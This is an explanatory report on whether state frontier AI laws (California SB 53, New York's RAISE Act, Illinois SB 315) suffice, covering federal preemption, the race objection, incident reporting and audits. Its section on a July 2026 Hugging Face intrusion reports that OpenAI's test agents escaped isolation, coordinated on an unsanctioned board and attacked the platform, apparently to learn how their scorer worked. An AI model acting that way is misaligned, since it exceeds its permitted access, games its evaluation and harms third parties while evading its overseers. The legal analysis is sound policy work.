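# Are state AI laws enough to govern frontier development? Federal preemption, competition between states and the race argument

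## What is being asked, and what would count as enough?

As of December 2026, almost all binding rules on how companies develop the most capable AI models in the United States come from California, New York and Illinois. Each state has passed a law covering the leading developers, while Congress has passed no comprehensive law on the subject. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the result a "de facto national compliance standard", because these developers will operate nationwide, including in those states.

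There are two reasons to doubt that state laws are enough. The first is that they may require too little, miss some developers, or be preempted by a hostile federal government. The second is the argument that binding safety rules either cannot pass or cannot last because AI companies and countries are in a race. That argument would apply equally to a national law.

### Frontier models and the companies that train them

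Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are AI models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, reserves the term "frontier model" for the most capable foundation models. Its examples from March 2025 came from eight companies, three of them Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent).

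Because "most capable" is hard to write into a statute, legislators use the amount of computation that went into training as a stand-in. California's law, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). An Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs at best about 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, one chip would take about 3,000 years to reach the threshold, and 100,000 chips would take about twelve days. Few organisations are involved because training at this scale requires so much hardware. *Leading AI companies*, a tracking page by the research institute Epoch AI, attributes the most powerful systems to "a handful of companies and research labs".

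Most of the duties in the state laws fall on an even smaller group, the large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train a frontier model and stay outside that group.

The legal threshold for a frontier model is fixed at 10^26 training operations. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* instead defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released, so the cutoff rises as the field uses more compute. In a few years, a model just above the legal threshold may be unremarkable and still count as "frontier" in law.

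State legislatures also distinguish developers, who build models, from deployers, the businesses that use those models to serve customers. Most state AI bills concern neither frontier models nor their developers. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, found only about a dozen AI safety bills among 1,102 AI-related bills in 2025, while 320 dealt with deepfakes. The trade group CCIA, which wants a single national rulebook, counted 1,134 state AI bills that year, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). MultiState's breakdown suggests that such totals are a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers.

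Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party. Serious things can go wrong before then, while the company trains and tests the model and, often, uses it internally. A thief could copy the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or the model could escape its developer's control. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk therefore covers development, storage and internal use. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's evasion of human control.

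The stage also matters legally, because a state has an obvious claim to regulate a product its residents use but a weaker claim to regulate a training run in another state.

### How the states and Washington share power

American states have a general power to legislate for the health and safety of their residents. Congress has only the powers listed in the Constitution, but these include regulating interstate commerce, and frontier AI is plainly an interstate business. Both the states and Congress can therefore regulate a frontier developer. When a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law displaces the state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Lawyers call this preemption.

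In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some matter. California did something similar on a smaller scale in SB 53, which bars its cities and counties from adopting rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Conflict preemption needs no such clause and applies where a company cannot obey both laws, or where the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. The Federal Trade Commission relied on this idea in July 2026, when it sought comment on a policy statement about state AI laws. The commission argued that where a state law such as Colorado's AI Act clashes with federal regulation, it is "impliedly preempted" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC)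 replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

Field preemption, the broadest kind, applies when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for state rules, even those that agree with the federal ones. Nuclear safety is a standard example. Frontier AI is a poor candidate at present because there is no comprehensive federal scheme.

Federal statutes also differ in how much state law they displace. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states may set a higher wage but employers may not pay less than the federal one. Floor preemption for AI would likewise displace weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force, while ceiling preemption would also bar the stricter ones. Illinois requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. If Congress passed a transparency law without audits, the Illinois requirement would survive under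 a floor but not under a ceiling. A moratorium bans state rules for a set period and need not replace them with federal ones.

### Landmarks, 2024 to 2026

- September 29, 2024. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, describe it as the first bill at state or national level to focus on extreme risks from frontier models.
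- July 1, 2025. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- September 29, 2025. California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.
- December 11, 2025. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
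- December 19, 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after legislators agreed to amend it towards California's model, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and the law firm Davis Polk gives January 1, 2027 as its starting date.
- July 6, 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out its annual third-party audit, which neither of the other two states requires. The audit duty begins in 2028.
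- July 23, 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with cosponsors from both parties. As introduced, it would bar new state obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19 one of the cosponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline that turns this bar into floor preemption.
- November 3, 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, on the count of Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and President Trump keeps his veto until January 2029.

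Only California's law has taken effect, so evidence of how these laws work in practice comes from one state and covers less than a year.

### Five tests of "enough"

State laws would be enough, as the term is used here, if they made every frontier developer take adequate precautions against catastrophic risk and kept doing so without help from Congress. A law can be much better than nothing and still fall short of that standard, which has five tests: content, reach, capacity, durability and rivals.

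The test of a law's content is whether it requires what safety needs. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose; they must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. This may be enough if developers already want to take sensible precautions and mainly need monitoring, but not if safety sometimes requires a step that no company would choose for itself, such as abandoning an expensive training run. A law passes this test only if it changes what developers do when a precaution would cost them a great deal.

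To have enough reach, the laws must bind every frontier developer, wherever its offices are. California starts from a strong position because many of these companies are based there. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the state. The laws are also worded to cover companies based elsewhere. Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, reads them as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which is "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world". But a state may struggle to enforce its law against a company in Beijing. It is also unclear how far that reading helps with a model that a company trains and uses only inside its own offices in, say, Texas.

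Even a well-drafted law needs people who can tell whether developers are complying. This is the test of capacity. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services and leaves penalties to its attorney general, neither of which specializes in AI. The federal government does have a specialist office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) lists under its newer name, CAISSI.

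Regulators' workload is likely to grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with alternative scenarios of 61 and 528 for the later date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected a total of 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. Both projections date from early 2025 and count models, whereas the state laws place most duties on companies. Knowing five companies well is more manageable for a regulator than examining 200 models, so the burden depends heavily on which the law requires.

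Durability means that a state law survives in the courts and in Congress. Preemption is the main threat from Congress. In the courts, a developer could invoke the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits state laws burdening interstate commerce even where Congress has not acted. A state legislature can also weaken its own law without being forced to. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a narrower law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits against the 2024 Act.

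The last test, rivals, is whether the rules still reduce risk if other states and countries do not copy them. Suppose a regulated company holds back a dangerous model and an unregulated competitor releases an equivalent four months later. The rule has delayed the danger by four months. That delay may be valuable if defenders use it to prepare, but it is much less than lawmakers hoped for.

These tests conflict with one another. SB 1047 had stronger content than the bills that followed it in California, New York and Michigan, including new liability for developers and a mandatory shutdown capability, but it never became law. The later bills dropped its most controversial provisions, as Phillips-Robins and Singer observe, and two of the three have since passed. A state law that regulates conduct far beyond the state's borders is also more open to challenge in court.

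### Three claims inside the race objection

People often object that regulating AI means losing the race. This objection combines three separate claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

The relocation claim is that developers will move away from places that regulate them. Newsom said in 2024 that SB 1047 could have a "chilling effect on the industry", as reported in ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, has warned instead that some services may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult (reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Testing these claims means looking at what companies did after earlier state laws and at what triggers the legal duty. If the trigger is serving customers in a state, a company that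 moves its head office is still covered unless it gives up those customers. Leaving all three states would mean giving up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, according to lawmakers' estimate reported by Dougherty (2026) for Capitol News Illinois.

The rival-country claim is that safety rules will slow American developers and let another country, usually China, take the lead. A federal law would not avoid this problem, because it would slow all American developers together. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist and founder of an AI start-up, argued that SB 1047 would harm American innovation (Fortune, 2024). Testing the claim requires measuring the time or money a rule takes from a developer in the same unit as the lead. A two-week delay would not by itself forfeit a six-month lead, but a delay of a year might. The test also requires asking what would happen if the lead were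 lost. Bommasani and colleagues point to an effect in the opposite direction, since a serious safety failure could undermine the credibility of American AI abroad.

The political claim is that politicians who fear that companies will move or that China will gain ground will not pass strong rules, or will not keep them. This could be true even if neither happened, because it depends on what politicians believe. The evidence comes from votes, vetoes, lobbying and elections, and some cases offer evidence both for and against the claim. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill, HB 286, which then died in the state Senate. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting senator in the June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI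 Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

A bill's failure supports the political claim only if fear of losing a race caused it, which is difficult to establish because politicians have other reasons to reject bills. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he did mention the danger of curtailing innovation, but his main complaints were that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger and that the bill ignored where people would use the models. He also wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", and a year later he signed SB 53.

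## What do the state frontier laws require, and how have they worked?

The three state laws require the largest AI developers to write a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish it, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. None requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model.

Much of the wording in the three laws is identical, because New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act to follow California's law and Illinois used most of the same definitions. Governor Hochul had objected that the original New York bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final wording appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026)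 and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) lists the New York act as Chapter 96 of the laws of 2026. The main provisions compare as follows.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
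| Safety framework | Publish, follow, review yearly | Same, with the contents described "in detail" | Same as California |
| Report on each new model | By the day of release | By the day of release | By the day of release, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
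| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Filing of ownership and contact details | No | Every two years | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
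| Who can sue for these penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 for the filing; January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits |

### A developer's own plan becomes binding

SB 53 lists ten topics that a safety framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards to apply in response, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The developer decides what the framework says on each topic, including what level of risk is too high.

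The framework has legal force because the company must "comply with" it. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model capable of expert help with biological weapons until two outside teams have tested the safeguards. If it releases such a model after only one team has tested them, it breaks state law, and the attorney general can sue for a penalty. A competitor that promises only to consider outside testing could release the same model without any outside test and still comply.

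Developers can also change their promises. They have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, and nothing in the text requires them to publish before the change takes effect. The company in the example could apparently drop its two-team rule, release the model the next day and publish the change and its justification four weeks later. It would still have to publish a report on the model at release, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, so the report would probably reveal the missing test.

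The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A test that a legislature wrote into a statute in 2025 might be useless for a model trained in 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compared six state bills with international and company frameworks and found that the bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror what the industry already does. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53's findings, which describe safety frameworks as a voluntary practice that the major developers already had but did not all follow consistently.

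A law that makes existing practice compulsory can still change behaviour, especially at companies that used to publish little or that would like to abandon a promise quietly. It helps least where a precaution is so expensive that no developer has promised it, which is the situation the test of content is about.

Every frontier developer must publish a report on each model, which gives outsiders something to check. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. A system card, the technical document many developers already publish with a new model, counts as the report if it contains this information. Developers are allowed to publish the report when they release the model, so neither the state nor the public gets time to study it first.

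Large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are the only routine information a state receives about an unreleased model. They are confidential, and SB 53 gives officials no express right to see the full assessments.

All three laws forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made reasonably and in good faith. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must keep the full text for five years and, where possible, describe and justify the cuts.

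### Incidents, whistleblowers and audits

The clearest difference between the states is the deadline for reporting a "critical safety incident". California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists this among the provisions that make New York's law "a marked departure" from California's. A company subject to all three laws will probably follow the 72-hour deadline. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

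The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. All three laws count the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

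Under this wording, if a foreign intelligence service copied the complete weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report it unless someone was hurt. According to the National Law Review, the original RAISE Act had broader reporting triggers, including the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model.

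Whistleblowers are especially important under these laws because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is following its own plan. California and Illinois forbid developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In a California retaliation case, once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

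These protections apply only to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices a problem has to rely on general whistleblower law. Illinois amended its general law to cover reports about violations of its new act. The final version of New York's act has no whistleblower section, although the original bill prohibited retaliation.

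Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires an outside check, an annual audit. The developer and its auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require that this happen on its premises and without copying. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and sends the redacted report to the state. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and proprietary information answered concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and the state's emergency agency, among others.

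An Illinois auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks and model reports, and must assess its internal controls. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe, so a developer with a weak plan and good records could pass. But an annual audit would catch a company that publishes an impressive plan and ignores it. Neither California nor New York has a routine way to detect this.

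All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but some of the drafting is careless. Illinois exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" of its act, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. New York's exemption for internal-use assessments cites section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A court would probably treat both as drafting errors, but an employee deciding whether to come forward might want more certainty.

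New York's office has the most freedom to extend its law without new legislation. It can write rules that add reporting or publication requirements, for example on what a developer must disclose after an incident. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider every year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but it can only recommend changes. The legislature would have to amend the fixed compute threshold.

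California and New York may let a developer meet an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting instead of their own. Illinois would accept federal compliance in place of compliance with its whole act, but only if the federal rules required independent audits at least as strict as its own.

### Which companies the laws reach

Figures for how many developers the laws cover differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's projection counts models rather than companies, and California's 2025 expert report lists eight companies only as examples. Neither figure applies the revenue threshold.

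The details of the compute and revenue tests also affect how many developers the laws cover. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train a model it intends to take past the compute threshold. The revenue test counts affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large corporation can count as a large developer. A business that only fine-tunes another company's model appears to fall outside the California and New York definitions, because they depend on the computing power the business itself used. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities and the Empire AI consortium.

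Better numbers should be available in 2027, because New York and Illinois must each publish a list of the large developers that have filed their ownership and contact details. The lists will make it easier to spot a company that wrongly stays off them, although neither state can easily measure how much computing power a company used for a model it keeps private.

In all three states, smaller frontier developers must report incidents, publish basic facts about new models and avoid misleading statements. But the main penalty clauses apply only to a "large frontier developer", so the attorney general could not use them to fine a start-up below the revenue line for failing to report an incident.

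For companies the penalties reach, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The total could be higher if a developer broke several duties, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day. Even so, a company weighing a costly delay against a fine would have little financial reason to wait. The publicity of a lawsuit by a state attorney general may deter it more.

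### No state can halt a training run or a release

None of the three acts gives an agency the power to stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. The New York and Illinois acts come closest, because they bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid its fee.

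This works more like a business registration than a licence. The statement covers the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, and the acts don't let officials reject a complete one because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus the unpaid fee.

An attorney general may have other options. All three acts leave existing law in place, and general consumer-protection statutes often allow a court to stop an unlawful business practice. A state could argue that releasing a model in breach of the company's own framework is such a practice, but it is unclear whether a judge would agree and block the release. The state would also need to learn of the breach before the release, so a report published that day would come too late.

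Earlier bills went further. The provisions that lawmakers removed, or left out when they started again, include these:

- SB 1047's shutdown requirement appears in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York, as CSIS points out.
- SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- SB 1047 also placed duties on companies that supply computing power. The current laws cover only developers.
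- Third-party audits were in several early versions. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* lists them, together with the "kill switch", among the measures that California considered and left out. In SB 53 itself, legislators added the audit requirement in July 2025 and deleted it before the final vote.
- New York's first version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final amounts are a tenth of that.
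- The original New York bill gave the attorney general access to the unredacted safety plan. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version moves oversight to the Department of Financial Services.

The ban on releasing a model of unreasonable risk was the most important of these for the test of content, because it would have applied even to a developer whose own framework allowed the release. But the ban was vague. Experts disagree about how likely a given model is to help someone build a weapon, and a developer could not be sure in advance which side a court would take. Supporters could answer that negligence law has always relied on what is reasonable, and that companies in other dangerous industries operate under that standard. But courts usually decide negligence cases after an injury, when they can see what went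 wrong, whereas a ban on release would require the same judgement before any injury had happened.

### California builds a voluntary audit system

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which returned California to auditing, this time without making it compulsory. The final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. It must also create a procedure for suspending or removing an organisation that, for instance, misrepresents its findings or has a conflict of interest.

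AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that the registry comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the law as Chapter 178 of the 2026 statutes.

SB 813 expressly allows developers not to hire an outside reviewer. A news item on a California State Senate page describes the two bills as the infrastructure for a voluntary system of third-party review. Developers have a modest legal incentive to take part, because an audit to a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, although it does not settle the case.

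Virginia has not gone as far. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, its SB 384 directs a legislative commission to study a framework for verification organisations, whereas earlier versions of the bill would have licensed them.

Illinois's audit duty begins on the day California's criteria are due, so Illinois developers will need to start choosing auditors before California has designated many, or perhaps any. Illinois does not require a state-approved auditor, so the audits can go ahead, but the first ones will depend heavily on what each auditor considers good practice. If California's criteria are good, Illinois developers could use them to choose auditors in later years.

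### The first year in California

The published frameworks are the part of California's record so far that anyone can examine. xAI's is brief, while other developers have published fuller ones. SB 53 requires a framework to cover all ten topics but sets no minimum level of detail, so a short one is not automatically a violation. The requirement that a framework "describes how" a company approaches a topic could mean a paragraph or a chapter. From January 2027, New York will require developers to describe the same topics "in detail", which should give its attorney general a stronger case against a thin framework.

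Other evidence is harder to obtain because the law keeps it confidential. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports to the state are all exempt from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing annual reports on incidents in January 2027, and the attorney general will do the same for whistleblower reports. Both offices must combine and anonymise the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. With so few developers, they may struggle to say much about an incident without identifying the company. New York's annual reports start in 2028, and Illinois's first is due by January 2029.

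Lawsuits would be easier to follow, since the attorney general can recover a penalty only through a civil action. But the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of compliance, because a state cannot sue over a broken promise it does not know about. Many of the promises in a safety framework concern what employees do out of public view, so the most informative case would probably begin with a report from an employee.

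The states also fund this work differently. New York and Illinois will divide the cost of administering their laws among the large developers, so state budgets need not limit how many specialists their offices hire. The industry also cannot deprive the offices of money by persuading legislators to cut general funding, though it could still press for smaller offices. Neither act sets a staffing level or requires the office to employ people who can evaluate a frontier model.

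SB 53 contains no such fee and appropriates no money. The Office of Emergency Services has to receive and review incident reports alongside its ordinary emergency work. For comparison, the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an agency forecast of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the auditor registry, which would have enrolled auditors and taken complaints about them. Examining the safety of frontier models would require rarer and more expensive skills than that.

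### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. The intrusion lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, the attack's main purpose seemed to be to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

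SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force. OpenAI is a large frontier developer, and the law covers models in testing as well as models on sale. The incident was therefore within the law's general scope if the agents ran on a model above the compute threshold, but it is much less clear that OpenAI had to report it.

An attack on a company's servers would not usually cause bodily injury, so the two parts of the incident definition that require it would not usually apply. The definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, but only above a high threshold of casualties or damage. California could argue that a smaller attack still counts as harm from a catastrophic risk that materialised. OpenAI could reply that such a risk has not materialised until the harm reaches the threshold.

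The deception clause fits better. The agents got around the isolation meant to contain them and coordinated on a channel nobody had approved. OpenAI might argue that breaking out of an environment is different from deceiving the developer, or that this happened during an evaluation. But the exception for evaluations covers only those designed to provoke the deceptive behaviour itself, and a test of hacking skill does not obviously qualify. The state would also have to prove that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and several hundred agents cooperating in a real attack is fairly strong evidence of that.

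If the incident did qualify, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it, from July 20 to August 4. Under the 72-hour rule that New York and Illinois chose, the deadline would have been July 23 at the latest. The public cannot use a records request to check whether OpenAI filed a report with the Office of Emergency Services, because the law exempts those reports. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, but that was separate from any report it owed the state. Hugging Face could also have reported the incident, since California's system accepts reports from the public, but the office only has to review reports from frontier developers.

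OpenAI could also be penalized under SB 53 for failing to follow its own safety framework, which the law requires to address the risk that a model in internal use will circumvent oversight. The company broke the law if the framework promised a particular form of containment that staff did not provide, but it did not violate the duty to follow its framework if staff did as the framework said and the agents escaped anyway, however serious the failure.

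California's formal options were limited even on the reading least favourable to OpenAI. The Office of Emergency Services could review a report and pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation if OpenAI had missed a deadline, misled the public or departed from its framework. SB 53 gave neither the power to order OpenAI to disconnect the agents, end the evaluation or delay its next model. OpenAI later paused some of its training voluntarily.

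The original RAISE Act would have applied to the case more easily, because it included critical failures of technical controls among the incidents developers had to report. New York's final law uses California's narrower definition, so a similar attack in 2027 would raise the same dispute about deception, with a shorter reporting deadline. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could check whether the developer had followed its containment plan, though perhaps not until the next annual audit.

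## Can one state's law bind developers across the country?

A state can influence developers nationwide through its market and its courts. Companies that sell there may follow its strict rule everywhere if that is cheaper than running their business differently in each state. The state's legal authority is narrower, because the Constitution limits what a state may demand of companies elsewhere and what it may force any company to publish.

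### The California effect

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" for the way strict rules in a large market spread to other places. His model was California's car emissions standards. Carmakers had to build cleaner cars to sell in California, which gave them less reason to oppose the same standards elsewhere. Other states and Congress later adopted many of those standards.

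Frontier AI has followed part of this pattern. Because New York and Illinois copied much of SB 53, a developer can largely satisfy all three laws with a single safety framework. In July 2025, before any frontier bill had become law, Phillips-Robins and Singer thought that similar state bills could lay the groundwork for harmonised standards, while very different ones could produce a patchwork. But Congress expressly allowed California to set stricter emission standards for cars than the federal ones, and the state has no similar permission for AI.

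Columbia law professor Anu Bradford described how European Union rules spread through markets in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She identified five conditions for this, which frontier AI meets to varying degrees: a large market, the capacity to enforce rules, strict rules, targets that cannot move away to avoid them, and products that companies cannot vary by market.

California's market is large enough that few developers would give it up to avoid publishing a safety framework. The state accounts for about a seventh of American economic output.

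California's capacity to enforce is much weaker. Companies extend a rule to their whole business when they expect a regulator to notice violations and punish them heavily. California's penalties are small and it has no specialist AI office, so developers have little reason to expect either.

SB 53 mostly requires what developers already do, so it can spread easily without changing much. Illinois's audit requirement is a better test of the California effect because most developers had not promised an audit. An auditor cannot sensibly check a company's framework for Illinois alone, so the audit would cover practices that affect users everywhere.

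How easily a developer can avoid a state's rule depends on what the rule regulates. A developer can move training by renting or building a data centre in another state, but its customers stay where they are. A rule that applies only to training inside California would therefore be much easier to avoid than one that applies to every model offered there.

Bradford's condition about splitting the product is partly met. A developer trains a frontier model once, at great expense, and sells access to it everywhere, so training another one for California would make little sense. Security is just as hard to divide, because a thief who copies the weights in one place can use them anywhere. Rules on training, testing and security therefore tend to spread.

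Access is much easier to divide by state. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 during a dispute with the country's data-protection authority, and a developer could refuse Californian accounts in a similar way. It could also switch off a single feature in one state. Some users would get around the block, and no block works once a developer has published a model's weights. But when customers use a model through the developer's own servers, a state can't assume that the developer will apply its access rules in other states.

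### Three developers under SB 53

The market gives a company a reason to comply, but California needs legal authority to punish one that doesn't. SB 53 leaves the extent of that authority unclear. The text reproduced by AGORA defines a "frontier developer" only by its training of a model, and neither that definition nor the definition of deployment mentions California.

Read literally, SB 53 would cover a laboratory that has never had an employee or customer in California. The legislature could have been more specific, as it was in AB 2013, a California law on training data that covers AI systems "publicly available to Californians" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). A court would probably avoid the literal reading, because California courts presume that a state statute does not regulate events elsewhere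 unless the legislature clearly intended it to.

The court must also have power over the company itself. Courts in a company's home state can hear almost any claim against it, but courts in other states generally need a claim connected to the company's activities there. These principles lead to different results for three kinds of developer.

A developer based in San Francisco is the easy case. Its managers write the framework, approve releases and handle incidents in California, so the state is regulating conduct within its borders even if the training run is in an Arizona data centre. All of SB 53's duties apply, including those on internal use and whistleblowers.

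A developer based in Texas that makes its model available to third parties in California is deploying it under SB 53, which gives California's courts a connection to the dispute. The state can reasonably require a report on that model, but its authority over the rest of the company's work is less certain. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover all its frontier models, including any that it keeps in Texas. If the company blocked Californian users, it would still meet the literal definition of a frontier developer, but the state would lose its best argument for applying the law.

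Suppose a Texas company trains a frontier model and uses it only to speed up its own research. The company hasn't deployed the model, so California's SB 53 doesn't require a report on it. But the company is still a frontier developer under the law's definition and, if its revenue is high enough, the law requires it to produce a framework and regularly send California summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use.

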